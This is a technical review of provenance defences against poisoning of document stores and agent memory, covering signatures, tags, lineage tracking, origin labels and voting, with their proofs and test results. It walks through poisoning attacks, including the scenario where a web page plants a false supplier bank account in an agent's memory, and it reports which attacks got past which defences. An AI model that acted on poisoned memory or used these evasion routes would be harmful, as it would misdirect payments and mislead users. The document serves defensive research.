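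DNSSEC avoids this because its designers made each signature cover exactly the set of records that a resolver requests, caches and hands out. C2PA does something comparable for video, where a tree of hashes lets a player check one fragment without downloading the others. For plain text with an embedded credential, the C2PA specification requires an ordinary hash over the file's bytes. Web pages pose a further difficulty because many sites assemble them afresh for each visitor, and even a different advertisement in the HTML changes the hash.

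A store can check the whole file before splitting it and record the result. The C2PA format does this for "ingredients", the older files that go into a new one. The editing software checks each ingredient when adding it, and the new file's credential records the outcome. The new file usually contains the ingredient's credential but not its full data, so nobody can recompute the old hash later. Readers therefore have to trust the software's recorded result, just as users of a document store have to trust its operator.

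Text that software derives from a document is harder to control than passages copied from it. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) examines a system that splits building regulations into passages and also writes short descriptions of the things and relationships they mention. The defence used a list of hashes of registered documents and kept every passage from an unregistered document out of the model's input, but it did not check the descriptions. When the researchers added a genuine but unregistered amendment, its wording reached the model through the descriptions in 14 of 16 measurable cases, and never through the passages. Text from a poisoned document could reach the model the same way.

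The same paper points out that a list of approved documents cannot be used to distinguish a poisoned new document from a legitimate new amendment, and in building regulation the newest amendment is often what the user needs. It also cites work on graph-shaped agent memories, where an untrusted write can change which records a search selects without altering any of the records, so checking the origin of each retrieved record would not reveal the change.

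### Checking documents on entry: RAGShield

Patil (2026), in *RAGShield*, proposes a system for government agencies that checks each document once, as it enters the store. The source attaches an attestation, a small signed record modelled on C2PA's. With *d* for the document, *s* for the source's identifier and *t* for the time, the main parts are:

$$h = \text{SHA-256}(\text{normalize}(d))$$

$$\sigma = \text{Ed25519}(k_{\text{priv}},\ h \,\|\, s \,\|\, t)$$

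Ed25519 is a common signature method, *k*<sub>priv</sub> is the source's private key, and the double bars join the values end to end. The "normalize" step removes invisible characters, hidden layers and undisplayed parts of web pages before hashing. The signature therefore covers roughly what a human reader would see, and an attacker cannot hide an instruction that only the model reads. RAGShield flags a document if this step removes more than 5% of it and blocks the document if the step removes more than 20%.

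This rule fits badly with C2PA's method for plain text, which stores each byte of the credential as one of 256 invisible characters. If the cleaning step also removed these characters, a 3,000-byte credential on a 10,000-character article would make up 23% of the file's characters, and RAGShield would block the article because of its credential. Software that used both would have to extract and check the credential before cleaning the text.

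Each source also has a trust score. The Federal Register and the US Code get 1.0, agency publications 0.8, reports from bodies such as the Government Accountability Office 0.6, public comments 0.3, and unsigned or unknown material 0.1. The signature does not cover this score, so the operator presumably has to keep the list of sources and scores somewhere safe. RAGShield then changes how the store ranks passages for a query *q*:

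$$\text{score}'(q,d) = \text{sim}(q,d) \cdot \tau(d)^{\alpha}$$

Here *sim* is the usual similarity, *τ* is the trust score and *α* sets how much trust counts. With *α* at 1, an agency publication with a similarity of 0.80 scores 0.64, while a public comment with a similarity of 0.95 scores 0.285. For legal and medical questions, RAGShield excludes everything with a trust score below 0.8.

In Patil's scheme, when a document is split into passages, each passage inherits the document's label. When the software combines several passages in one input, the whole input takes the worst label among them, and the model's answer inherits that label. This preserves provenance after the original hash stops working, but a passage's label is only a field in the operator's database and is not signed by the source.

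Patil's treatment of unsigned documents is less clear. The design blocks them on entry, yet it also gives unsigned legacy content a score of 0.1 and describes fallback levels for sources that cannot sign yet. For instance, a page fetched over an encrypted connection from a known official address could have a trust score of at most 0.5. An operator would have to decide between strictness and coverage, much as a resolver operator does when a zone's signatures fail. (The fallback levels existed only on paper in the first prototype, which also imitated the signatures with HMACs. A later version used real Ed25519 signatures.)

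Checking documents only on entry leaves the store exposed afterwards. An insider could replace a document that has already passed without triggering another check, so Patil suggests recording each document's hash to let the system detect the change. To catch an insider with a valid signing key, RAGShield compares new documents with established ones and flags those that seem to contradict existing documents on the same subject, have no support elsewhere, or lie unusually far from existing material. Because these checks assess content, a real change in the law could trigger them as easily as a forgery.

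RAGTRAP, another research design, signs a provenance entry for each passage. A signature at this level can cover the exact text the model will read, so software can check it at retrieval and detect whether anyone altered the passage inside the store. The publisher usually cannot make this signature because it does not know in advance where a given store will split the text. If the store's own software signs after splitting, the signature authenticates the passage as the store produced it, but linking it to the publisher still depends on an earlier check of the whole document.

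### Tags and a majority vote: SMSR

The basic mechanism is simpler for agent memory because there is no outside publisher whose signature could break. In *SMSR*, the server uses its secret key to add an HMAC tag to every legitimate write. When the agent searches its memory, the server drops every entry whose tag is missing or wrong, which stops an intruder who writes directly into the database. The tag covers the session and time as well as the text, so the intruder cannot change a genuine entry's date or move it to another session. The key has to stay out of the application's code, in a dedicated secrets store or a hardware module, and replacing it makes all earlier memories unusable.

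The server also tags false statements that a customer talks the agent into saving, so *SMSR* adds a second component designed for cases where some tagged entries are bad. Suppose an employee asks how much notice a contractor must give, and one of the twenty tagged entries that look relevant contains a planted false answer.

1. The system draws 5 of the 20 entries at random and asks the model to answer from those alone.
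2. It repeats this with a fresh draw until it has five answers.
3. A second model acts as a judge and labels each answer correct, malicious or neither.
4. The system takes the most common label and returns the first answer that has it.

The planted entry has a 25% chance of appearing in any draw, so it will usually influence only a minority of the answers. With 11 candidates, the chance per draw would be 45%. The method works best when the memory holds plenty of sound entries on the subject, and it becomes less effective as an attacker adds more bad ones. *SMSR* turns this reasoning into a formal bound on the attacker's chances.

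Voting on labels instead of exact wording matters because honest answers to the question about notice may read "30 days", "one month" or "thirty days in writing", while answers based on the planted entry tend to repeat its phrasing. If the system counted identical strings, two matching false answers would beat three correct ones that were each worded differently. *SMSR* calls this the consistent minority effect.

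The judge is the hardest part of the design to picture in ordinary use. *SMSR* defines a successful attack as one that produces a false claim specified beforehand, so a tester can check whether that claim has appeared. A company's judge model would see a question and an answer, and would need a reliable way to determine which notice period was right. If it had one, it could arguably answer the question itself. The vote also requires five answers and five judgements, while an undefended agent needs only one answer. That might be acceptable for a compliance question but not for every step of a long task.

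### Keys, a log and ancestors: MemLineage

MemLineage, the design by Ouyang and Hou, keeps much more information with each entry. Besides the text, an entry records its writer (a user, an agent, a tool or an external source), a hash of the original source data, a hash of the model's input at the time of writing and a trust level. It also lists its parents, the earlier entries that influenced it, with a weight for each. The writer's key signs all these fields together, so nobody can later remove a parent from the list without invalidating the signature. The software puts the fields in a standard form before signing, for the same reason that a resolver standardises DNS records before checking them.

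Separate keys show whether the user or the agent wrote an entry, which *SMSR*'s shared server key cannot do. However, the host program, which runs the agent, holds all these writers' private keys. An intruder who took over the host could sign as any of them, and Ouyang and Hou exclude that case from their threat model.

The system then adds each entry's hash to a Merkle tree, a structure that summarises a long list in a single hash. With eight entries, the software hashes each one, joins the eight hashes in neighbouring pairs and hashes each pair, which gives four. It repeats this to get two hashes and finally one, called the root. Changing any entry changes its hash, then the hash above it, and so on up to the root. To show that entry 3 belongs to the list, the software supplies three hashes: that of entry 4, the one covering entries 1 and 2, and the one covering entries 5 to 8. Anyone who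 has the root can combine these with entry 3 and check that the result matches the root. The same proof for a list of a million entries needs at most 20 hashes.

MemLineage's log follows a format designed for public records of website certificates. New entries go at the end, and a deletion adds a marker instead of erasing anything. This helps expose silent deletions, which signatures on individual entries don't reveal, because anyone who kept an earlier root can detect that the history has changed. The root must be stored where an attacker cannot replace it. The log also cannot show that a search should have returned a particular entry.

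So far, the design establishes who wrote each entry and that it is intact. Lineage is meant to handle entries that an honest writer based on dishonest sources. The parent links form a network, in which an entry can have many parents. Material from the open web is labelled External, and an entry that the agent derives from other entries is labelled either Derived-Trusted or Derived-Untrusted. A derived entry is untrusted if there is a path to it from an External ancestor on which every link has a weight above a chosen threshold. Further summarising does not remove the label, as long as the link weights stay above that threshold.

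Ouyang and Hou offer three ways to set the weights. The software can give every retrieved entry the same weight, have a second language model estimate how much each one contributed, or read the attention values inside the main model, which indicate how strongly it drew on each part of its input. The last option requires access to the model's internals, which customers of a commercial model usually do not have. The threshold is also a compromise, because a low one catches long chains but marks more harmless notes as untrusted. In one of their simulations, where the estimated influence faded with each rewriting, a threshold of 0.30 was safe for a single rewriting but had to be lowered to 0.10 for a chain of five.

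The labels take effect at a gate in front of sensitive tools, such as those that transfer money, write files, run code or send data to outside servers. Before each call to such a tool, ordinary software checks the entries in the model's current input and blocks the call if an untrusted entry is part of the justification for the call. The agent can still read and quote that entry. Making this decision outside the model is probably the most important choice in the design, because models don't reliably follow markers in their input. The gate can also check individual details of a call and, for example, replace a suspicious value with one from an authorised source.

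### One web summary in both systems

Suppose a company's purchasing agent, while researching suppliers, reads a web page that falsely claims a supplier called Northgate has changed its bank account. The agent summarizes the page in its own words, including the new account number, signs the summary with its own key, and saves it to memory. Three weeks later, an employee who has never seen the page asks the agent to pay Northgate's latest invoice.

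In *SMSR*, the summary arrives through the normal route, so the server gives it a valid tag using the server's own key (the agent has no key in this design). The entry passes the check three weeks later. If the memory also contains many invoices and messages with the old account number, most random draws will omit the summary, and the vote will probably favour the old account. If the summary is one of only a few notes about Northgate, it will appear in most draws, and the judge would have to recognise the account number as malicious with nothing in the number to suggest it. In both cases, *SMSR* votes on answers, so a developer would have to make sure the agent did not send the payment during any of the five runs.

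In MemLineage, the page enters the store as External. The agent's summary has a valid signature from the agent, an entry in the log and a link to the page as its parent. The link should have a high weight, because the account number came only from that page, and the summary becomes Derived-Untrusted. When the employee asks for the payment, the store returns the summary with its label. The agent can mention that a web page reported a new account, but the gate blocks any transfer that relies on it. A signature check alone would have allowed the payment, because the agent did write the summary.

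That outcome depends on the system recording the parent. If the second model gave the page a weight below the threshold, the summary would look trustworthy, and the signature would protect the mistaken record of ancestry as firmly as a correct one. The gate would also block a legitimate payment if Northgate really had changed banks and announced it on its website, until the user or another trusted source confirmed the account. Most companies would accept that delay for a bank transfer, but an agent that books travel or updates software from web pages all day would run into it constantly.

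### Guidance for developers

Amazon's guidance already recommends integrity checks when an agent reads from its memory, and *SMSR*'s tags are one way to implement them. Such a check detects entries that someone altered or inserted outside the system's normal write process, but it would accept the Northgate summary.

Other official documents mention the danger or provide general controls. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, included "Vector and Embedding Weaknesses" in its 2025 top ten for applications built on language models, and *SMSR* reads that entry as covering poisoned retrieval. Patil links RAGShield's layers to 15 controls in the US government's security catalogue, NIST SP 800-53, including the one on protecting supply chains. The mapping is Patil's own, and a federal agency could satisfy a general supply-chain control without signing any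 passages.

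## What the proofs and formal analyses establish

A proof about a signing scheme covers every attack that its model allows, including attacks nobody has tried, but nothing outside the model, so the proof's conditions matter as much as its result. Operators can usually meet those conditions for DNSSEC records and for tags that keep outsiders from writing to a memory store. The conditions are much harder to meet when an authorised user or the agent itself writes the false text, as the agent did in the Northgate summary.

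### What DNSSEC promises

Arends and colleagues describe how DNSSEC lets a resolver verify that a record came from the holder of the zone's key and that nobody has changed it. DNSSEC also lets a resolver verify that a name, or a type of record at that name, does not exist. Without this proof of absence, an attacker who could not forge an address could still make a site unreachable by forging a reply that its name does not exist.

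As standardized, DNSSEC does not check whether an address is correct, so a record containing a zone operator's typing error validates like any other. It does not keep queries or answers secret, because the designers of DNS treated its data as public. It does not protect servers from overload, and checking signatures gives attackers a new way to cause it. If a user's device leaves validation to a resolver, the guarantee ends at the resolver.

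Showing that the standards' rules achieve these aims takes separate work. The rules are spread over several documents, and *Mind the Gap* (2025) modelled them together to look for weaknesses in how they interact. Proofs of absence were one difficulty, because NSEC sorts names alphabetically and NSEC3 sorts them by hash. The model therefore needed separate logic for each to check whether a record proves that a name is missing. The model also tracks each cached record's freshness and the circumstances in which the resolver validated it, which can reveal records that stay in the cache after the guarantee behind them has lapsed.

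Agent memory could have a similar problem. The tag in *SMSR* covers an entry's time of writing but no expiry date, so an outdated note would keep passing the check until the operator replaced the server's key.

### Forging a tag

*SMSR* proves that an outsider who can add entries to the database, but does not know the server's key, has at most a 2<sup>−256</sup> chance of producing a valid tag. That is about 1 in 10<sup>77</sup>. The proof relies on the standard assumption that HMAC outputs look random to anyone without the key. (Strictly, the chance grows with the number of attempts, and the bound should allow for somebody finding a flaw in HMAC itself, but neither makes a practical difference.)

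The outsider in this model can add entries but cannot change or delete existing ones. Changing a tagged entry would break its tag anyway, but leaving out deletion is a gap in the model, because removing an entry leaves every other tag valid.

### Could a filter do the job by reading the text?

*SMSR* also argues that a defence needs some record of provenance made when an entry is written. Its theorem covers any deterministic filter that uses only an entry's text and the user's query to decide whether to admit the entry. It assumes that for any query there is fluent text with an embedding as close to the query's as the attacker likes, and concludes that some poisoned entry will always get through. In the proof, the attacker adds one false sentence to a long passage on the right topic. The sentence hardly moves the embedding, so the entry still passes any similarity threshold.

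The proof covers only filters that admit whatever is similar enough to the query, so it does not support a claim that broad. A filter that rejects everything also decides by content, and no attack gets past it. That filter is useless, but it refutes the theorem as stated. A more practical counterexample is a filter that admits only passages on a fixed list of approved texts. An attacker could not get a new false claim past it, but it would work poorly for agent memory because agents need to save text that nobody has approved in advance.

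A narrower argument is valid. Suppose a company's personnel office changes the notice period for contractors from 30 to 60 days and saves a note of the change. An attacker could have saved the same note a month earlier, when it was false. A filter that is given only the note and the query has to treat the two notes alike, so if it admits the genuine one, it also admits the forged one. A tag can distinguish them, provided the attacker is not an authorised writer.

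### The bound for authorised writers

For poisoned entries with valid tags, *SMSR* relies on its majority vote. Let *m* be the number of candidate entries, *t* the number of poisoned ones among them, *k* the number drawn for each run and *n* the number of runs. The chance that a run contains no poisoned entry is:

$$p_{\text{clean}} = \binom{m-t}{k} \Big/ \binom{m}{k}$$

The proof takes the worst case, in which every run with a poisoned entry produces the attacker's answer. The attacker then wins if at least half of the runs, rounded up, contain one, and the probability of that is the bound:

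$$\delta = \sum_{i=\lceil n/2 \rceil}^{n} \binom{n}{i}(1-p_{\text{clean}})^i \, p_{\text{clean}}^{\,n-i}$$

If each run draws 5 of 20 candidates and one candidate is poisoned, 11,628 of the 15,504 possible draws omit the poisoned entry, so each run is clean with probability 0.75. Over five runs, the chance of exactly three poisoned runs is 8.8%, of four 1.5% and of five 0.1%, so the chance of at least three is 10.4%. The poisoned entry's rank among the 20 does not affect these figures, because the draw ignores rank.

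The guarantee weakens quickly as the attacker adds entries:

| Poisoned entries among 20 | Chance that a run is clean | Bound on the attacker's success | Candidates needed for a bound of 10% or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.0% | 10.4% | 21 |
| 2 | 55.3% | 40.2% | 39 |
| 3 | 39.9% | 68.4% | 57 |

An operator therefore needs roughly 19 candidates for every poisoned entry, and has to estimate in advance how many poisoned entries an attacker could plant. *SMSR* suggests rejecting near-duplicates and limiting how much each user can write. A small store gives much less protection. With ten sound entries on a subject, the bound is 41.5% if there is one poisoned entry and 94.5% if there are three.

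More runs lower the bound only if each run is more likely to be clean than poisoned. With one poisoned entry in a pool of 20, seven runs reduce the bound to 7.1% and eleven reduce it to 3.4%. With three, a run is more likely to be poisoned, so going from five runs to seven raises the bound from 68.4% to 71.2%. *SMSR* mentions more runs as a possible remedy against five or more poisoned entries, but in a pool of 20 they would raise the bound.

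The theorem also doesn't quite match the algorithm. The proof is based on a majority, at least three malicious labels out of five, but the algorithm picks the most common of three possible labels. Two malicious labels can therefore tie with two correct ones if the judge labels the fifth answer "neither". The published algorithm has no rule for breaking such ties. If ties were resolved in the attacker's favor, two poisoned runs could be enough, and the worst-case bound for a single poisoned entry would rise from 10.4% to 36.7%.

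A more serious gap is that the theorem limits only how often the winning label is "malicious". If the judge mistakes the attacker's answer for a correct one, the system could return that answer even when only one of the five runs was poisoned. With one poisoned entry among 20, at least one run is poisoned 76.3% of the time. *SMSR* acknowledges that an attacker might learn to fool the judge, and suggests periodically changing the judge model and varying its instructions. These measures may well help, but the proof doesn't cover them.

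### Distrust along recorded links

Ouyang and Hou prove something different about MemLineage: distrust persists through any number of rewritings, as long as the record of ancestry is good enough. The system numbers its trust levels from 0 for trusted material to 3 for outside sources, and levels 2 and 3 count as untrusted. A new entry *c* gets its level from its parents *p*:

$$\text{trust}(c) = \max_{p} \; \mathbf{1}[w(p,c) > \tau] \cdot \text{trust}(p)$$

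The bracketed term is 1 if the link's weight *w* exceeds the threshold *τ*, and 0 otherwise. The new entry therefore takes the worst level among the parents whose links have weights above *τ*. If every link on a path from an untrusted entry has a weight above *τ*, the last entry on the path is also untrusted. The proof applies the rule for new entries to each link in turn.

In the Northgate case, suppose the threshold is 0.30, the link from the web page to the agent's summary has a weight of 0.90, and the link from the summary to a later note has a weight of 0.60. The theorem guarantees that the later note is untrusted. If the second link had a weight of 0.20, it would fall below the threshold and be left out of the calculation. If the note had no other strong parent, it would then get level 0, the same as something the user typed.

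This fallback is permissive for a gate that guards payments, although Ouyang and Hou call it conservative because the software does not invent an untrusted ancestor without evidence. In their own checks, the sensitive action went ahead when the untrusted parent was missing from the record. With a threshold of 0.30, the action also went ahead when the untrusted parent's weight was 0.20, but not when the weight was 0.50.

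A stricter setting denies sensitive actions that rely on a note with no recorded parents. If the user directly saved a harmless reminder to send an email, this setting blocks that too, unless the user confirms it or the note links to a trusted parent. Giving every retrieved entry full weight removes the uncertainty about scores but marks more harmless notes as untrusted, and it can't help if the software never recorded the parent.

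### Authority tied to origin

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) argues that links between memory entries are a poor basis for trust because attackers can influence them. Louck's design labels each entry as coming from the user, a trusted tool, the agent or an untrusted outside source, according to the channel it arrived through. A sensitive action may use a value from an untrusted entry only if two independent trusted sources confirm the value or the user approves that exact action. The company's supplier registry and Northgate's bank could together confirm the new account number, but ten web pages repeating it could not, because they are untrusted sources.

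Louck calls a defence malleable if an attacker can raise an entry's authority without real consent from a trusted source. The attacker might get the agent to paraphrase the text, get a trusted tool to repeat it, or plant several copies to imitate agreement. To test different rules against such attackers, Louck described the memory in TLA+, a language for modelling systems as states and steps, and used a program called TLC to explore every state the model could reach. The model has three memory slots, at most two sessions and a requirement of two confirming sources. It produced three results:

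- When the gate decided by content, or by links that paraphrasing can alter, TLC found a route to a forbidden action: untrusted text enters, the agent paraphrases it, and the action goes ahead.
- With the origin labels switched off, TLC also found a forbidden action.
- With the labels and the confirmation rule in force, TLC found none in any of the 3,270 reachable states.

Because real memories hold far more than three entries, Louck extended the result by writing an invariant, a condition that should always hold and that includes the security rule. TLC started from every state of the small model that satisfies the invariant, including states the system could never reach, and confirmed that no single step breaks it. Louck then argues by hand that none of these steps depends on the number of entries or sessions. The argument is convincing for such a simple model, but a computer has checked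 only the small version, and Louck leaves a full machine proof to future work.

My main reservation would apply to a proof of any size.

By assumption, paraphrasing in the model changes an entry's text and links but leaves its origin label in place. Preserving that label is the hardest step in a real system, where the agent writes a new note and the software has to work out which untrusted text went into it and carry the label over. Under Louck's rule, the output of a call inherits the worst label among its inputs. That is close to MemLineage's simplest setting, in which every retrieved entry counts at full weight, so the two designs are more similar than the theorems suggest. The result with the labels switched off shows only that this gate needs them, not that every possible defence does.

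Louck acknowledges the other limits. Every guarantee depends on data being labelled correctly when it is written, so if a tool the system trusts is compromised, its false output would be labelled as trusted. The software may lose track of a value that the agent pieces together from several fragments in its input. The design guards only actions, so untrusted text can still bias an answer.

### The formal analysis of C2PA

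C2PA uses standard cryptography, but analysis has found serious problems with the rules around it. Golaszewski and colleagues identify two security goals in the specification: a verifier should detect any change to the credential, and any change to the parts of the file that the hash covers. They add three goals that they consider essential. The signer and the verifier should agree on the time-stamp, different verifiers should agree about the same file, and a verifier should detect a change anywhere in the file. They conclude that C2PA meets none of these five goals.

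The formal analysis used CPSA, a program that searches for the essentially different ways a protocol can run. It showed that the signer and the verifier can end up with different time-stamps. The time-stamp covers the signature, but nothing in the signed data refers to the time-stamp, so someone can replace it without invalidating the signature. An agent that used this date to pick the newer of two medical leaflets could pick the wrong one.

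The remaining findings come from reading the rules and testing products. C2PA makes checking for revoked certificates optional, partly to protect users' privacy, so a verifier may accept a signature from a key known to be compromised. Golaszewski and colleagues count this as a failure of all five goals. That is a reasonable standard for a security system, but the failure requires a compromised key, so it does not show that anyone could alter a signed document unnoticed.

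Anyone can change the bytes that the hash leaves out without needing a key. Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone stored a photo's location in those bytes. When the researchers replaced the location, a verifier displayed the false one without a warning.

The full study by Golaszewski and colleagues examined version 2.2 of the C2PA specification. C2PA does not appear to have published a separate reply, but version 2.3 and the Pixel 10 Pro include some of the suggested changes. The researchers say version 2.4, from April 2026, addressed none of their remaining concerns.

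Even a credential that met all five goals could mislead by omission. Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026), in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, generated 500 images with an AI model and added an invisible watermark to mark them as synthetic. They then signed them with credentials that mentioned only an edit in a photo program. The credentials were cryptographically valid, because C2PA does not require a signer to declare that an image came from AI. (They used certificates they had made themselves, so a verifier with a trust list would have called the credentials valid but not trusted.)

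DNSSEC also differs in giving every signature an expiry date. *Combating the Effects of Cyber-Psychosis* (2025), which compares standards for signing data, points out that C2PA does not define a lifetime for the files it protects. A time-stamped leaflet with an outdated dose could keep a valid credential long after the health agency had replaced the leaflet.

### Removing a signature

An attacker who cannot forge a signature may try deleting it. In DNSSEC, this fails for a signed zone because the parent's signed DS record shows that the zone's answers should be signed, and Arends requires the resolver to treat an unsigned answer as bogus.

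C2PA has no real equivalent. C2PA's white paper (2025) describes adoption as opt-in, and no authority above the publishers keeps a signed list of which ones always sign. C2PA's *Content Credentials* specification also encourages software makers to let creators decide whether to include certain provenance data. This protects a photographer who needs to stay anonymous, but it also means a missing credential has many innocent explanations.

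Nemecek and colleagues note that deleting the credential from a watermarked AI image leaves the watermark behind. The watermark suggests that the image is synthetic but does not prove that it ever had a credential. C2PA's soft bindings can recover the deleted credential if a search of a repository finds a match. A failed search is inconclusive, because the publisher may never have registered the file or the attacker may have damaged the watermark.

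Memory stores are in a better position because one operator controls all writes and can require every entry to have a signature or tag.

| System | Evidence that a signature should exist | If an attacker removes the signature | If an attacker removes the whole item |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNSSEC | Signed DS record in the parent zone | The resolver withholds the answer | The resolver rejects a denial without signed proof |
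| C2PA | None in general; sometimes a watermark or repository match | The file looks as if it never had a credential | Nothing reveals the loss |
| *SMSR* | The operator's rule that every entry has a tag | The server drops the entry | Nothing reveals the loss |
| MemLineage | The operator's rule that every entry has a signature | The software drops the entry | The log can reveal the loss to anyone with an earlier root |

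Dropping an entry only prevents the agent from acting on it. An attacker who can strip tags from *SMSR*'s entries can still make the agent lose information, and each correct entry dropped weakens the majority vote.

### Assumptions the proofs share

All of these guarantees depend on secret keys. DNSSEC's guarantee for example.de depends on the keys of the root, .de and example.de, because whoever controls a parent zone's key can vouch for a false key below it. *SMSR* recommends replacing its key every 30 to 90 days, and at least weekly to limit the damage if an attacker takes over the signing server. But frequent replacement makes it harder for the 10.4% bound to apply, because each new key makes all earlier entries unusable. With weekly replacement, the store would have to collect 20 relevant entries on a subject within a week before the bound applied.

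The proofs about memory also assume that nothing enters the store unrecorded. In *SMSR*, any path that bypasses the signing server's controls makes the tags useless. In MemLineage, a missing parent link makes an untrusted note look trustworthy, and a wrong origin label does the same in Louck's design. A company that connects several agents has to close these gaps wherever one agent passes its output to another, and *SMSR* leaves signing that output to future work.

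Finally, the proofs apply only if the software that signs, labels and checks entries stays intact, which is hard to ensure for agents that run code. If code from a planted document, as in the *MemoryGraft* attack, can reach the process that holds the keys, it can sign any entry.

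## Controlled tests of signed memory and signed document stores

In laboratory tests, signatures and tags stopped every attack by outsiders who could not sign. On their own, they made no measurable difference when an authorised user or the agent itself wrote the false text. Researchers did better against those attackers by adding defences such as a vote over random samples, a record of where each entry came from, or a separate log of the agent's actions.

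### How the researchers set up the tests

Six projects have published results. Four are defences whose design or proofs appear above: *SMSR*, MemLineage, RAGShield and Louck's origin labels. In the fifth, *Proof-of-Execution Memory*, Rahman and Kim (2026) tested a log that records which safety checks an agent has actually carried out. Kapelinski and Kreutz designed the sixth, *RAGtrap*, for cleaning a document store after its operator learns that a source is bad.

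| Test | What the researchers attacked | Main sample |
|---|---|---|
| *SMSR* | A policy assistant at an invented company | 15 scenarios, with the main settings repeated to 450 trials each |
| Ouyang and Hou | A scripted agent memory, then live models | One scripted run per attack, 10 to 20 live trials per setting, six pairs of banking tasks |
| Patil | A store of 500 Wikipedia passages | 63 attack documents, 200 questions |
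| Louck | Agents running on eight models | 192 trials for each route of attack |
| Rahman and Kim | Agents running on three models, in three kinds of task | 180 or 300 trials per model |
| Kapelinski and Kreutz | A document store with a known attacker | 1,000 suspect passages, 206 mixed documents |

In all six studies, the people who designed the defence also tested it. Kapelinski and Kreutz came closest to an outside check, because they took their attack texts and labels from other research groups. Most of the others compared their defence with their own versions of rival defences, which may be weaker than the originals.

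The tests also started from favourable conditions. Software had signed, tagged or labelled every genuine entry, and no outsider stole a key, though Patil did include insiders who could sign. A company adopting one of these systems today would have a store full of unsigned notes and documents, and none of the tests measured what happens during that transition.

### Signatures alone

*SMSR* simulated an assistant that answers employees' questions about company policy. Its memory held ten tagged notes on subjects such as expense limits and data retention. Each of the 15 scenarios paired a correct answer with a false one. Claude Haiku 4.5 played the agent and also judged its answers. When an outsider wrote false notes directly into the database, the undefended agent gave the false answer in 93 to 100% of scenarios. Once the server required tags, none of the 105 attempts succeeded.

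That zero was predictable because the server discards untagged entries before the model sees them. The test of the alternative, a filter that looked for suspicious keywords and unusual text, was more informative. The filter let through 87 to 100% of the attacks because the false notes read like ordinary policy updates.

The tags did nothing against authorised writers. False notes that arrived through a legitimate account received valid tags, and the attack again succeeded in 93 to 100% of scenarios. Two other tests found the same division:

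| Test | Who wrote the false text | Attack success without a defence | With a signature or tag check alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SMSR* | Outsider | 93–100% | 0% |
| *SMSR* | Authorised writer | 93–100% | 93–100% |
| Patil | Outsider, with no signature or a forged one | 8.0–13.0% | 0% |
| Patil | Insider who can sign | 8.0–11.0% | 8.0–11.0% |
| Ouyang and Hou | Outsider | Succeeds | Blocked |
| Ouyang and Hou | Attacker whose text the agent signs | Succeeds | Succeeds |

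The percentages are not comparable between tests. Patil spread 63 attack documents over 200 questions, so most questions had little planted text to retrieve, and even an undefended store did fairly well.

Ouyang and Hou ran three scripted attacks. In the first, an outsider signed an entry with an unregistered key. In the second, a poisoned record entered through a path the agent treated as legitimate, so it had the agent's own signature. In the third, the agent summarised an untrusted source and signed the summary. Signature checks alone stopped only the first attack, while the full MemLineage system stopped all three. Each result is a single yes or no from a fixed script. They repeated the comparison 1,000 times and got identical output, which shows that the script is deterministic but does not measure how often a live attack would work.

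### Insiders and edited documents

With all its layers on, RAGShield had an attack success rate of 0% against every attacker who added new documents, including insiders who knew the design and planted extra documents to support their false claims. The upper bound of the 95% confidence interval was 1.9%.

The signatures may have contributed little to this result. When Patil switched them off and kept only the content checks, the attack success rate was still 0% for every group, including outsiders. Patil reasonably argues for keeping both layers because content checks offer no cryptographic guarantee, but the experiment doesn't provide evidence for this. There were also no successful attacks or false alarms at any setting of the system's main thresholds, which suggests that the planted documents were easy to tell apart from the genuine ones. Patil also wrote simplified versions of the two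 rival defences.

Patil then looked for an attack that would get past RAGShield. An insider replaced 20 documents already in the store with copies that each had one number changed, and 17.5% of the attacks succeeded. RAGShield missed the edits because it checks documents only on entry. The edited passages had an average similarity of 0.9964 to the originals, too close for a comparison of embeddings to tell them apart. Patil did not test the suggested remedy of recording each document's hash.

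The content checks also need a clean store to compare new documents with. They still blocked every attack when 2% of the store was poisoned before RAGShield started, but the attack success rate rose to 5.7% with 5% poisoned and 12.9% with 10% poisoned.

A later version of RAGShield relies mainly on extracting amounts, such as tax deductions, from each passage and checking them against other sources. In a test on 2,742 passages of US tax guidance, it stopped all 430 attacks that altered or misdated a figure, while a defence based on embeddings let 81.6% through. Attackers who knew how it worked got past it in 43 of 139 attempts by presenting the figures in forms the software could not read. Unlike a signature, this method can catch a false number from an authorised writer. However, it works only where several honest sources publish the same number.

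### Sampling and voting

*SMSR* handles authorised writers with its majority vote over random samples of memory. How well this worked depended on how many genuine notes the store contained and how many poisoned ones the attacker added:

| Genuine notes in the store | Poisoned notes | Attack success in 450 trials | Calculated bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 37.8% | 41.5% |
| 10 | 2 | 80.0% | 81.2% |
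| 10 | 3 | 92.7% | 94.5% |
| 20 | 1 | 8.0% | 10.4% |

The vote was almost useless with three poisoned notes in the small store. *SMSR* did not test two or three poisoned notes in the larger store.

The results generally follow the theory, with one exception. When the attacker used a different set of wordings in the small store, the success rates were 43.1%, 83.1% and 96.2%, each slightly above its bound. Any one of these excesses could be chance, but all three are in the same direction, possibly because the algorithm uses a looser rule than the majority rule in the proof.

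In a first run of 15 scenarios, the vote appeared to reduce the attack's success rate to 13.3%, or two successes, but over 450 trials the rate was 37.8%. Several other figures in the test still rest on small samples, including the drop in correct answers to harmless questions. The assistant answered 90% of these correctly with no defence or with tags alone, and 85% with the vote. *SMSR* reports 80 such trials across four configurations, so each probably had 20, and the five-point drop would amount to one question.

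*SMSR* also compared its method with a defence that uses no signatures, modelled on A-MemGuard. The model answers once with the retrieved notes and once from its own knowledge. If the answers disagree, the system returns the one from the model's own knowledge. With 20 genuine notes and one poisoned note, the attack succeeded in 3.8% of 450 trials, against 8.0% for *SMSR*.

*SMSR* calls the two results comparable because their confidence intervals overlap. But they barely overlap, and a direct comparison of 17 successes with 36 favours the unsigned defence, at least if the trials are independent. *SMSR*'s advantage is its calculated bound, which the unsigned defence lacks.

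The rival defence may achieve its low rate by discarding the memory most of the time. A model has no information of its own about an invented company's policies, so its own answer will disagree with a correct note as readily as with a false one. *SMSR* does not report how often this defence leads to correct answers, which users would also care about.

In a more realistic test, the attacker talked to the assistant through its normal interface instead of inserting the false note directly, and the assistant wrote and tagged the note itself. The note reached the pool of candidates in all 150 trials. The assistant later gave the false answer in 65.3% of them without a defence and in 5.3% with *SMSR*. The vote produced all of that improvement, since the tag on the false note was valid.

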